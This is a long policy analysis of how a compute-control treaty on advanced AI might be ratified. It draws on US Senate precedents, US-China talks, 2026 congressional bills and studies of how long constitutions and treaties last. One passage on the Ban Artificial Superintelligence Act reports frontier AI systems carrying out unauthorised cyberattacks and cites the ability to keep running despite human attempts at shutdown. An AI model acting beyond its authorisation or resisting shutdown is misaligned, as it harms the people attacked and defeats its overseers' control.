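Outsiders can learn something about China's leadership from its decision to ratify a treaty. By the time a text reaches the Committee, the ministries, the armed forces and the Party have usually settled their differences over it, and ratification then commits the government publicly. That commitment does not seem to be automatic, since China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has ratified neither.

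China's behavior would be the main evidence of whether it had accepted a treaty. During the 2010s, officials in some northern provinces under-reported air pollution to protect local industry, and reporting improved after the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials who see an AI company as a source of growth would have the same motive to overlook an undeclared computing cluster, even if Beijing had ratified the treaty in good faith. Foreign governments would have to rely on inspections, since no Chinese opposition party or newspaper could expose the breach.

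The ratification procedure also affects bargaining. An American negotiator can plausibly say that the Senate will reject a clause, an advantage Putnam described in his two-level game. A Chinese negotiator can cite opposition from the army or nationalist opinion, but can hardly claim that the Standing Committee will reject a clause.

### The League of Nations

In 1919 the US Senate had to decide whether the United States should join the League of Nations, which was part of the peace treaty with Germany. Article X of the League's covenant obliged members to protect one another's territory against outside attack. Critics said this would let foreign governments draw the United States into wars, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Others worried about the League's effect on the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States claimed a special role in the Americas,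 and about Britain's dominions having their own votes in the League.

Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed fourteen reservations. Under one, the United States would have no duty to defend another League member unless Congress agreed in that case. President Woodrow Wilson thought this reservation destroyed the League's main promise and told Democrats to vote against the treaty with Lodge's reservations.

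In November 1919 the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles both with Henry Cabot Lodge's reservations and without them. Most senators wanted to join the League of Nations in some form, but Wilson's supporters and the senators who opposed any League together defeated Lodge's version. In March 1920 some Democrats broke with Wilson, and the treaty with reservations won a majority but not the required two-thirds. A simple majority rule would have produced consent, though Wilson might still have refused to ratify a text he disliked.

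Wilson had called for the 1920 presidential election to be "a great and solemn referendum" on the League. His party lost by a landslide. The result was a poor guide to public opinion on the League, because the winner, Warren Harding, had been vague about it, and several leading Republicans had told voters that electing him was the surest way to join. Americans were also voting on prices, strikes and eight years of Democratic government. The United States never joined the League, which lasted until 1946.

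The episode is relevant to any draft treaty that allows force, such as the one by Scher and colleagues, which lets members attack facilities that pursue superintelligence. Senators would probably demand, as Lodge did, that Congress decide each time whether to use force. Other governments then could not be sure that the United States would act, or that it would stay out of the way.

### Two inspectorates the Senate accepted

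The Senate has twice approved international bodies with inspectors, and both times it protected American control over what they could do.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached the Senate in 1957. Opponents objected that American uranium and know-how could end up in communist hands, and that foreign governments would have votes on their use. The Senate approved the Statute by more than the required two-thirds, but attached an understanding that any amendment had to come back to the Senate, and that the United States would leave the agency if the Senate refused an amendment other members had adopted.

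The IAEA is often proposed as a model for AI governance, but the 1957 US vote on its Statute is weak evidence that legislators will accept foreign inspection at home. The Statute let inspectors visit projects that the agency helped or that governments volunteered. As the main nuclear supplier, the United States expected inspections to happen in other countries. It later offered its civilian plants for inspection under an agreement that took effect in 1980 and excluded sites with direct national security significance.

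The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test because it opened American factories to inspectors. It bans chemical weapons, requires states to declare their chemical plants, and allows routine visits as well as "challenge inspections" of any site in a member state at short notice. The United States signed it under President George H. W. Bush in January 1993, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November.

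The Senate took more than three years. Jesse Helms, the Republican who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that inspectors could not reliably find small stocks of poison gas and that the most dangerous states would not join. He and others also feared that inspections would expose company secrets and violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and they thought the articles on sharing defensive technology would help hostile members. The administration withdrew the treaty from a planned vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose.

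Industry support and a deadline helped to change the outcome. The largest chemical trade association supported the treaty, partly because companies in countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. The treaty was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, and without ratification the United States would have had no seat on the body that ran it. The Senate consented five days before that date, with a few votes to spare.

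The consent came with 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and another required officials to obtain search warrants where a site's owner refused entry. Clinton also promised to consider withdrawing if other members used the technology-sharing articles to undermine export controls. The law Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the treaty allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. American chemical companies did not file their declarations until 2000, so the country was in breach of its obligations to the inspectorate for about three years after joining.

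The convention has lasted, and no party has seriously pushed for withdrawal. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. But for decades after 1997, no member requested a challenge inspection, the power that had most alarmed senators. So this record offers little evidence of how Americans would react to foreign inspectors who arrived every month and could stop work at the country's most valuable companies.

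Conditions like these would fit badly with the draft by Scher and colleagues:

| What the Senate or Congress insisted on before | What the draft provides | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments return to the Senate (1957) | The Council amends by consensus | The president could veto an amendment, but the Senate could not |
| Samples stay in the country (1997) | Developers give inspectors from both countries their code and data | American code would reach Chinese officials |
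| The president may refuse an inspection (1998) | Inspectors must approve medium-sized training runs on site | Refusal stops a declared run, but could protect a hidden one |

The last conflict is the most serious. In the ordinary permit system, a government that turns inspectors away harms only its own developers. But when inspectors want to visit a suspected secret cluster, turning them away defeats the purpose of the agreement, and China would surely claim the same right to refuse.

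### The test ban

Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996, and he sent it to the Senate the next year. Helms held it in committee for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, Republican leaders agreed to one on less than two weeks' notice, which left little time for hearings. A majority of senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, and Clinton asked for one too, but the leaders could not agree on terms.

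In October 1999 fewer than half of US senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Opponents argued that seismic stations would miss very small explosions and that, without testing, nobody could be certain the country's ageing warheads still worked. Supporters replied that any test too small to detect would have little military value. Both sides could cite respected scientists. Senators in such a dispute must decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate, which is partly a judgement about values. A debate on hidden AI training would be similar but harder, because a training run leaves no seismic trace.

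The wider treaty also suffered from its entry rule, which requires 44 named states, those with nuclear technology at the time, to ratify before it can enter into force. Nearly thirty years later, nine of them had not ratified or had revoked their ratification. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked this in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position. China's position also appears to depend on the Senate's. Any one of the 44 states could block the treaty, a problem described earlier under the odds of unanimity.

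Much of the institution planned under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already exists, although the treaty is not in force. A provisional organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. It cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and did not resume it after the Senate rejected the treaty. Governments can therefore build a good deal of monitoring without ratification, as long as it does not intrude on any country's territory. For AI compute, that might include counting chip exports and using satellites to monitor power use.

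### The Iran deal

Under the nuclear agreement of July 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted close monitoring by the IAEA, and in return the United States, five other powers and the EU lifted sanctions. The governments did not sign a treaty. American officials called the text a set of political commitments, and the secretary of state, John Kerry, told members of Congress that passing a treaty had become impossible.

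Congress insisted on a vote anyway, through a review law passed in May 2015, but the law shifted the burden from the deal's supporters to its opponents. Opponents of a treaty need only a third of the Senate plus one to defeat it. To stop the Iran deal, they had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then override the president's veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Majorities in both houses opposed the agreement, but Senate Democrats kept the resolution from coming to a final vote, and the deal went ahead.

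The Iran nuclear agreement left American sanctions laws in force, so presidents had to keep suspending them with waivers that lapsed after a few months. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, signed the waivers several times, then stopped in May 2018 and withdrew the United States. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year after the withdrawal.

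The chip updates that Aarne and Petrie propose would work similarly. A keyholder would sign every three months, and a new president could stop signing without asking anyone. The chip system would be more durable in one respect, because the other approvers could extend the old rules without the president.

Trump left both the Iran deal, which was not a treaty, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved overwhelmingly, so the lack of treaty status alone does not explain the deal's collapse. A stronger explanation is the deal's lack of support in both parties. A text that can win two-thirds of the Senate must have substantial support in both, which leaves a successor from the other party with fewer allies for a withdrawal. Obama did not submit the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty because it lacked that support, and a vote would have revealed the lack of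 support but not created any. A statistical comparison of treaties with other agreements also has to account for differences in initial support.

Obama's defenders can reasonably answer that the alternative was no deal. For about three and a half years, Iran held much less enriched uranium than before. If a compute agreement only had to cover a short dangerous period, one that a president could make quickly might be worth having, even if it would probably not survive the next election.

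### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI requires far less of governments than any of these. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets no limit on compute and does not cover national defence.

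The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign the convention, and Canada and Japan followed. Two years later it was still not in force, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By September 2026 only the EU, which is not a member state, had deposited its ratification document, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states.

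Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting rights-based AI rules as soon as they sign, before the monitoring that might embarrass them begins. Signing does legally oblige them to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic laws. It would also create a conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but would interpret the text and monitor how governments apply it.

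Such delay is weak evidence of public opposition, because hardly any voters have heard of the convention. It is better evidence that governments put off even mild commitments when nothing forces a decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a date after which states that stayed out were at a disadvantage. A compute treaty could do the same, for instance by limiting chip exports to states that had not ratified, though a legislature that consented under such pressure might resent it later.

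### An accord among companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No legislature approved it, and it has no legal force. It does not restrict training or chips.

In the accord, the companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nobody can break a promise to believe something. Its writer worked on binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, whose lawyers would insist on "will" or "shall". The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly and develop standards. By law, an agreement with CFIUS must be effective, verifiable and enforceable,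 and the writer judges that the accord meets none of these tests.

The accord might still lead to regulation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as leaving that possibility open, and companies that have publicly endorsed outside audits will find it harder to call them impossible. But the accord, which Trump describes as "self-policing", also lets the firms that a scheme would restrain write the first version of the rules. If their standards became the basis of a law, regulatory capture would have begun before any public approval.

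### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The week before the companies signed the accord, the United States and China, both of which any compute treaty would need, agreed to keep talking. At a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel and, according to the White House, to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A formal dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aims were avoiding misunderstandings, comparing ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

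Seventeen Democratic senators had asked for much more in a letter written on the eve of the summit. They called for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means of checking compliance, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. They compared the task to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had made the same comparison ten days earlier when he urged Trump to negotiate a comprehensive treaty, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Approving a treaty would take about four times as many senators as signed the letter.

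Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

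Because the understanding has no text, the Senate and the Standing Committee have nothing to approve or reject, and the two leaders could later disagree about what they promised. It covers military decisions but not AI training. VOA reported that Trump said around the time of the summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The rivalry over chips intensified a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the American Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in third countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. One of them, Guo Shan of Hutong Research, thought Trump was less able to deliver on his promises after his party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November.

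### Bills in Congress

A country can also set up a compute control scheme by ordinary law. Several bills in Congress would do part of this, but none had passed by early December 2026. All lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The mildest came from John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch controlled by the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that more study would mean more delay, as Anadolu Agency's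 *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. The Senate never voted on the bill, although headlines said it had blocked it, so the episode shows only one senator's opinion.

The most sweeping bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, introduced a week later. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training outright. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the rules were written and the department was fully staffed. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years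 in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that advanced systems would afterwards need federal approval before deployment.

This is a compute control scheme run by one country, and it gives officials considerable discretion. The department's secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year. The end of the pause would depend on staffing, which a president could speed up with friendly appointments or delay by leaving posts empty. The ban depends on a definition, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of its criteria, including the abilities to accelerate AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running despite human attempts at shutdown. Existing models arguably have the first two abilities, since the Associated Press reports that frontier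 systems write their developers' internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The ban's reach would depend largely on whether officials and judges required a system to meet every criterion or only some.

Sanders also wanted the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A US law can instruct officials to seek an agreement, but it cannot bind China. American developers would have to stop with only a promise that diplomats would try to stop developers in other countries.

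The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026, stops short of licensing and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The bill may lose its bipartisan support, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal law. In December, Congress had still not settled whether federal rules should replace state rules at all, according to the Associated Press.

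The restriction most likely to pass soon would limit China's compute rather than America's. After a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, lawmakers of both parties tried to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some restrictions. Congress passes a defence bill every year because the armed forces depend on it, so members may vote for the bill without having a view on chips. Passing the controls this way would create a legal power quickly, but the vote would be poor evidence that anyone accepted that power. The controls could also make a treaty harder to negotiate, since Beijing would be discussing limits on its chips with a government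 that had just cut off its supply.

The Democrats who take over in January will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Assuming that they all vote together and nobody is absent:

| Route | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law, with the president's signature | 4 senators, to reach the 60 votes that end a debate |
| Ordinary law, over the president's veto | 11 senators and up to 31 representatives |
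| Treaty | 11 senators |

The need for the president's cooperation is a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard, so he would probably veto a law that required permits. Congress could override that veto if enough Republicans broke with him, but it could not force through a treaty the same way, because only the president can negotiate one and send it to the Senate.

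## Statistical comparisons of how long approved institutions last

A few case histories cannot separate the effect of the approval route from other differences between the cases. Some researchers have instead compared hundreds of constitutions, or thousands of international agreements, to see whether those approved in one way last longer or work better than the rest. Constitutions are a reasonable stand-in for a compute control scheme because they also bind people who opposed them and are harder to change than ordinary laws. The comparison is loose, though, because a constitution often falls along with a whole system of government, while a regulator can lose its powers without any wider political upheaval.

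### Counting institutions that have not ended

The average age at which constitutions end is a poor guide to how long they last, because it leaves out every constitution still in force. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to follow patients, avoids this problem. For each year of age, the analyst counts how many institutions were running at the start and what share of them survived the year. Multiplying the shares for every year up to a given age gives the chance of surviving to that age.

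Suppose ten countries set up compute authorities at different times. Two authorities end in their third year. Two others are still running but only five years old when the study stops, so they drop out of the count at that age. Of the remaining six, three end in their eighth year and three are still running after ten years.

| Year of age | Running at the start | Ended that year | Share that came through | Chance of surviving so far |
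|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 40% |

Two of the authorities still running were only five years old. Survival analysis uses those five years and assumes that the two will go on to fare like the others. Averaging only the five authorities that ended would give an average lifespan of six years, and counting every authority still running as a survivor would wrongly show that half had lasted ten years.

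### What lengthens a constitution's life

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, applied this method to 792 constitutions adopted since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and about four in five by age 50. The risk of ending peaked at around 10 years and again at around 35, and constitutions did not seem to become secure until nearly 50. Officials who hope, as Tucker does, that an institution can earn legitimacy by standing the test of time may therefore have to wait decades.

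Elkins and colleagues later estimated that half of constitutions are replaced within nineteen years. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they named three features that help a constitution last: flexibility, specificity and inclusion. They argue that a president who wants more power than the constitution allows can amend a flexible one but may discard a rigid one. Citizens can stop the president only if enough of them resist together, which is easier when they know the rules and regard them as their own.

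The 2007 paper reports the effect of each feature as a hazard ratio, the factor by which it multiplies a constitution's yearly risk of ending. For a court with the power to review laws, the ratio was 0.57. Such a court would lower a 5% yearly risk to just under 3%, raising the chance of reaching age twenty from 36% to 56%. Ease of amendment had a larger effect. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, against 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

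Part of the amendment result follows from how Elkins and colleagues define amendment. They count a change as an amendment if politicians follow the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if they do not. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, and under this rule it still has the same constitution. An easily amended constitution is therefore less likely to "die", even if little of the original text remains. Under the same rule, a compute authority would count as surviving even if amendments had removed most of its powers.

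Inclusion is hard to measure across two centuries, so Elkins and colleagues used rough signs of it, including whether a constitution had to be approved by a referendum or an elected convention and whether the country was becoming more democratic at the time. In the most autocratic states, the yearly risk of a constitution ending was 1.41 times as high with public ratification as without it. Each additional point on a 20-point democracy scale multiplied that ratio by 0.91, so in sufficiently democratic countries public ratification went with a lower risk. They suggest that the risk was higher in autocracies because a referendum under a dictator confers no real legitimacy.

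This is the paper's best evidence that public approval helps an institution last, but it is weak. The link with democracy passes only the loosest of the usual statistical tests. The researchers also filled gaps in the data with averages, which they warn can make marginal results look firmer than they are. The measure combines referendums with elected conventions, so it can't show which of the two made the difference.

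Long, detailed constitutions lasted slightly longer than shorter ones. The researchers had expected the detailed ones to end sooner, because detail gives a president more rules to break.

Individual constitutions can last much longer than any of these averages. Norway's dates from 1814, and the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* attributes its survival to flexibility. The United States constitution is even older, although it is short and very hard to amend.

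If the finding on amendment applies to compute, states might abandon a scheme that relies on the chips Aarne and Petrie describe, because its rules would be hard to adjust. Making the rules easier to adjust would bring back the problem of stale consent.

### Taking part early or late

A dictator's constitution can last for decades, so longevity is only one measure of success. In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) examined whether countries became more democratic after adopting a new constitution, using data on 138 constitutions in 118 countries between 1974 and 2011. Countries' scores on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), rose after 73 of these constitutions and fell or stayed the same after 45. No rating was available for the rest.

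They divided constitution-making into drafting, debate and ratification, and rated public participation at each stage as low, mixed or high. At the ratification stage, a free and fair referendum counted as high, approval by an elected body as mixed, and an executive decree as low. The ratings therefore allow a rough comparison of referendums with legislative votes. They then used regression to estimate the effect of participation while holding constant wealth, population, foreign aid, natural resources, ethnic diversity and earlier democracy scores.

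The table gives the estimated gain in Polity points from a more participatory process at each stage. The standard error, in brackets, measures how much the estimate could vary by chance.

| Years after adoption | Drafting | Debate | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.2 (1.1) | 1.1 (1.4) | −0.3 (1.1) |
| 4 to 6 | 3.2 (1.1) | 0.4 (1.3) | 1.1 (1.0) |
| 8 to 10 | 2.7 (1.5) | 1.2 (1.7) | 1.2 (1.1) |

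Only the estimates for drafting are large compared with their standard errors. Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that reformers should involve citizens at the start, and that a referendum at the end is unlikely to make up for leaving them out then. They set out to challenge the political theorist Jon Elster, who had argued that the public should have its say mainly at ratification, because drafters who expect a vote will write a more moderate text.

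The table does not settle that dispute. Four to six years after adoption, the estimate for drafting is 2.1 points higher than the estimate for ratification, but the standard error of that gap is about 1.5 if the two estimates are independent, so chance could easily explain it. The other two rows are no more conclusive. On a second index of democracy, ratification also had a statistically significant effect after eight to ten years. Open drafting is associated with more democracy, but it is much less certain that it matters more than a referendum. Only 17 of the constitutions had high participation in drafting, and missing data left between 63 and 78 constitutions for the regressions.

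Countries that are already becoming more democratic are more likely to let the public take part in constitution-making, so a change that had already begun may be wrongly attributed to the constitution. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to rule this out by using general strikes in the three years before adoption to predict participation. More strikes went with more open constitution-making, and the effect on democracy held when they counted only the part of participation that strikes predicted. This method works only if strikes affect later democracy solely through the constitution. That assumption is hard to accept, because a general strike can also bring down a government or force an election.

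Other studies have found mixed results. According to Eisenstadt and colleagues, Jennifer Widner's data on 195 constitutions showed no link between public consultation and better protection of political rights, while John Carey found that more inclusive drafting went with more democracy three years later. Elkins and colleagues cite Devra Moehler's survey evidence from Africa that people saw constitutions approved by referendum as more legitimate. In Uganda, she found that taking part taught citizens about democracy but also made them more sceptical of their government.

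Eisenstadt and Maboudi, who wrote the 2015 study with a third researcher, revised its message in *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019). They extended the data to 195 constitutions and separated popular participation from group inclusion, meaning whether the main groups in society took part in the process. When they considered both, inclusion was "what matters". The paper opens with the three widest consultations ever held, in Iceland, Egypt and Chile. Iceland never ratified its draft, Chile failed to negotiate one, and Egypt's 2012 constitution lasted no more than six months.

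### Agreement among parties

If inclusion matters more than mass participation, a bargain between rival parties might achieve as much as a referendum. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) argue in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* that it does. When parties with different supporters must agree on a constitution, none of them knows who will govern next, so all have reason to protect the opposition. They tested this on constitutions from 1900 to 2015 that countries adopted or implemented under democracy, according to an earlier version of their work, *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018).

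Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in countries' democracy scores rather than the scores themselves. Suppose country A, whose parties agreed on a constitution, moves from 4 to 8 on a democracy scale, while country B, where one party imposed its own text, moves from 5 to 7. A gained 4 points and B gained 2, so the estimated effect of the agreement is 2 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 1 point. According to the *Online Appendix to "Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy"*, they used windows of up to ten years before the constitution-making process began and ten years after the constitution took effect.

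One study found that constitutions backed by several parties did more for liberal democracy, especially in the early years. Later, elections change the balance between the parties, and a government may go back on a deal its predecessors made. The inference fails if the countries compared were already changing at different rates. Where parties could agree on a constitution, politics may have been getting calmer anyway, and democracy might have improved under any text.

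The two explanations also overlap in the data. Eisenstadt and colleagues rated drafting as highly participatory if voters had freely elected a special body to write the text, and such bodies wrote about ten of the 17 constitutions in that group. These bodies usually consist of rival parties that have to bargain with one another. Some of what the 2015 study attributed to citizens may therefore have come from party negotiators.

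In *The Veil of Participation*, Hudson measured how much the public's suggestions changed the text of constitutions in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland, and found that they changed little. The strength of the parties explained much of the variation. Strong parties rarely take up outside ideas because they arrive with positions of their own, while weaker parties are more open to them. Hudson describes participation as a veil between citizens and the elites who do the real drafting. The study covers only three countries and measures changes in wording, so it does not test whether participation helps a constitution to last. Public involvement might still lead people to accept a constitution without changing its text, although people who learned that nobody had used their suggestions could also resent it.

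A government planning a compute control scheme could apply both findings by seeking the main opposition party's agreement before any public vote. The benefit would probably be largest while the parties to the deal kept roughly the same strength. That might be long enough for a scheme meant to last through a few dangerous years of AI development.

### Treaties and executive agreements

American international agreements allow a more direct comparison, because the same government approves them by different routes. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) compares treaties with agreements that Congress authorises by ordinary law. It counts an agreement as ended when it disappears from the State Department's published list of agreements in force. An earlier version of the paper covers all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported in the list between 1982 and 2012.

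Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko allowed for other influences, including which president had signed them. This conflicts with the view of legal scholars such as Oona Hathaway, who regards executive agreements as the more reliable commitment because a president acting alone would find them harder to leave. Nyarko's explanation is that winning the votes of two-thirds of the Senate takes time and favours, so a president who does it signals to other governments that the United States intends to keep its word.

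Koremenos (2019) objects that time on the list is only a proxy for commitment. Two governments can ignore a treaty for decades without removing it, while an agreement to build a dam ends when the dam is finished. The list also does not distinguish treaties that a government broke from those that ended as planned. START I, a nuclear arms treaty, expired in December 2009 and was removed from the list a year later.

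The comparison is also weaker evidence about votes in Congress than it seems. According to Nyarko, Congress usually authorises executive agreements in advance and in broad terms, and has approved only a small number after negotiators finished the text. Most of the executive agreements in the comparison therefore never had a vote of their own. A compute agreement that both houses debated and passed as a finished text would have little in common with them, and might last as long as a treaty. Nyarko also excludes looser arrangements, such as the Iran deal, as a novel form.

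### Who chooses the route

Nyarko's explanation makes his result harder to use. If presidents choose the treaty route for commitments they already mean to keep, treaties will last longer even if the Senate's vote has no effect. Suppose a government makes 100 solid agreements, each with a 2% risk of ending each year, and 100 shaky ones, each with a 10% risk. It sends 80 of the solid ones and 20 of the shaky ones to the Senate and makes the rest as executive agreements.

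| | Solid | Shaky | Still in force after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 80 | 20 | 72 of 100 |
| Executive agreements | 20 | 80 | 44 of 100 |

The treaties in this example last much longer than the other agreements, but the approval route has no effect on durability. Requiring Senate approval for the fragile agreements would not make them more durable. It would also prevent foreign governments from inferring anything from the president's choice of route.

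Researchers can control for differences they have measured, such as who was president or the subject of the agreement, but no dataset records whether a government privately intends to keep its word. A US president who voluntarily sent a compute agreement to the Senate would give Beijing useful evidence of commitment. If senators insisted on a treaty against the president's wishes, they could still demand changes or defeat it, but Beijing could infer much less from the agreement being a treaty.

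Referendums have a similar problem, and the bias can go in either direction. Governments that can choose often hold a vote only when they expect to win, as Irish ministers arguably did on same-sex marriage, and popular measures tend to last under any procedure. Other governments call a referendum because their own party is split or the subject is too bitter for parliament to settle. Institutions approved in those votes start with more opponents, so referendums could look worse than they are.

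These comparisons also leave out failed proposals. A dataset of adopted constitutions excludes Iceland's 2011 draft, however many people helped write it. Suppose 60% of schemes put to a referendum pass and 60% of those last twenty years, while legislatures approve 90% of the schemes put to them and half of those last as long. Among adopted schemes, the referendum looks better, by 60% to 50%. But a government choosing between the two routes has a 36% chance of getting a lasting scheme by referendum and a 45% chance through the legislature. Lenowitz's objection to ratification by default does not depend on either figure.

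Eisenstadt and colleagues checked for one kind of selection bias. Countries that write new constitutions may differ from those that keep their old ones, but correcting for this statistically barely changed their results. The correction does not account for how countries writing a constitution choose between a referendum and a vote in parliament.

Laws that fix the approval route in advance offer cleaner evidence. Irish governments must hold a referendum to change the constitution and German governments cannot, so the route doesn't depend on how popular a government thinks its proposal is. But Ireland and Germany differ in many other ways, and their governments still decide which proposals to make. Researchers could remove the effect of that choice only by assigning the route at random, which they can do with survey respondents but not with countries.

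## Experiments on whether losers accept a decision

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages that were applying to a national programme for money to build roads, water supplies or irrigation channels. Each village had to propose two projects, one on behalf of everyone and one chosen by women alone. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by a ballot of all adults, with a separate ballot of women for the women's project. In the other 32, representatives chose at village meetings, as usual. In both groups, the candidate projects came from earlier discussions in each hamlet.

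About 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials or representatives of village groups, in villages with an average population of 2,200. An average of 807 people voted in the ballots, or 79% of those eligible. Interviewers questioned about five people in each village. Where villagers had voted, the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme was 13 points higher. The share who said they would contribute labour, money or food to the building work was 17 points higher, though these pledges were not binding.

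Voters were more satisfied even though the projects chosen were much the same. Roads and bridges made up about 60% of the general projects, those chosen on behalf of everyone, under both procedures. Men could vote only on the general project, and they became clearly more satisfied with it but not with the women's project. Olken concludes that taking part probably raised satisfaction in itself. The effect on willingness to contribute fell from 17 points to 10 when he allowed for the project's type and location and for whether it was the respondent's favourite.

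Where the project went still mattered more than whether people had voted. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well the choice matched their wishes, people's ratings were about 0.10 higher if the project was in their own hamlet and about 0.05 higher if they had voted.

Bargaining is another possible explanation. Villagers who had a ballot were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for its neighbour's project by promising to press the district government for a road later. Olken found no systematic evidence of such deals, but he could not rule them out.

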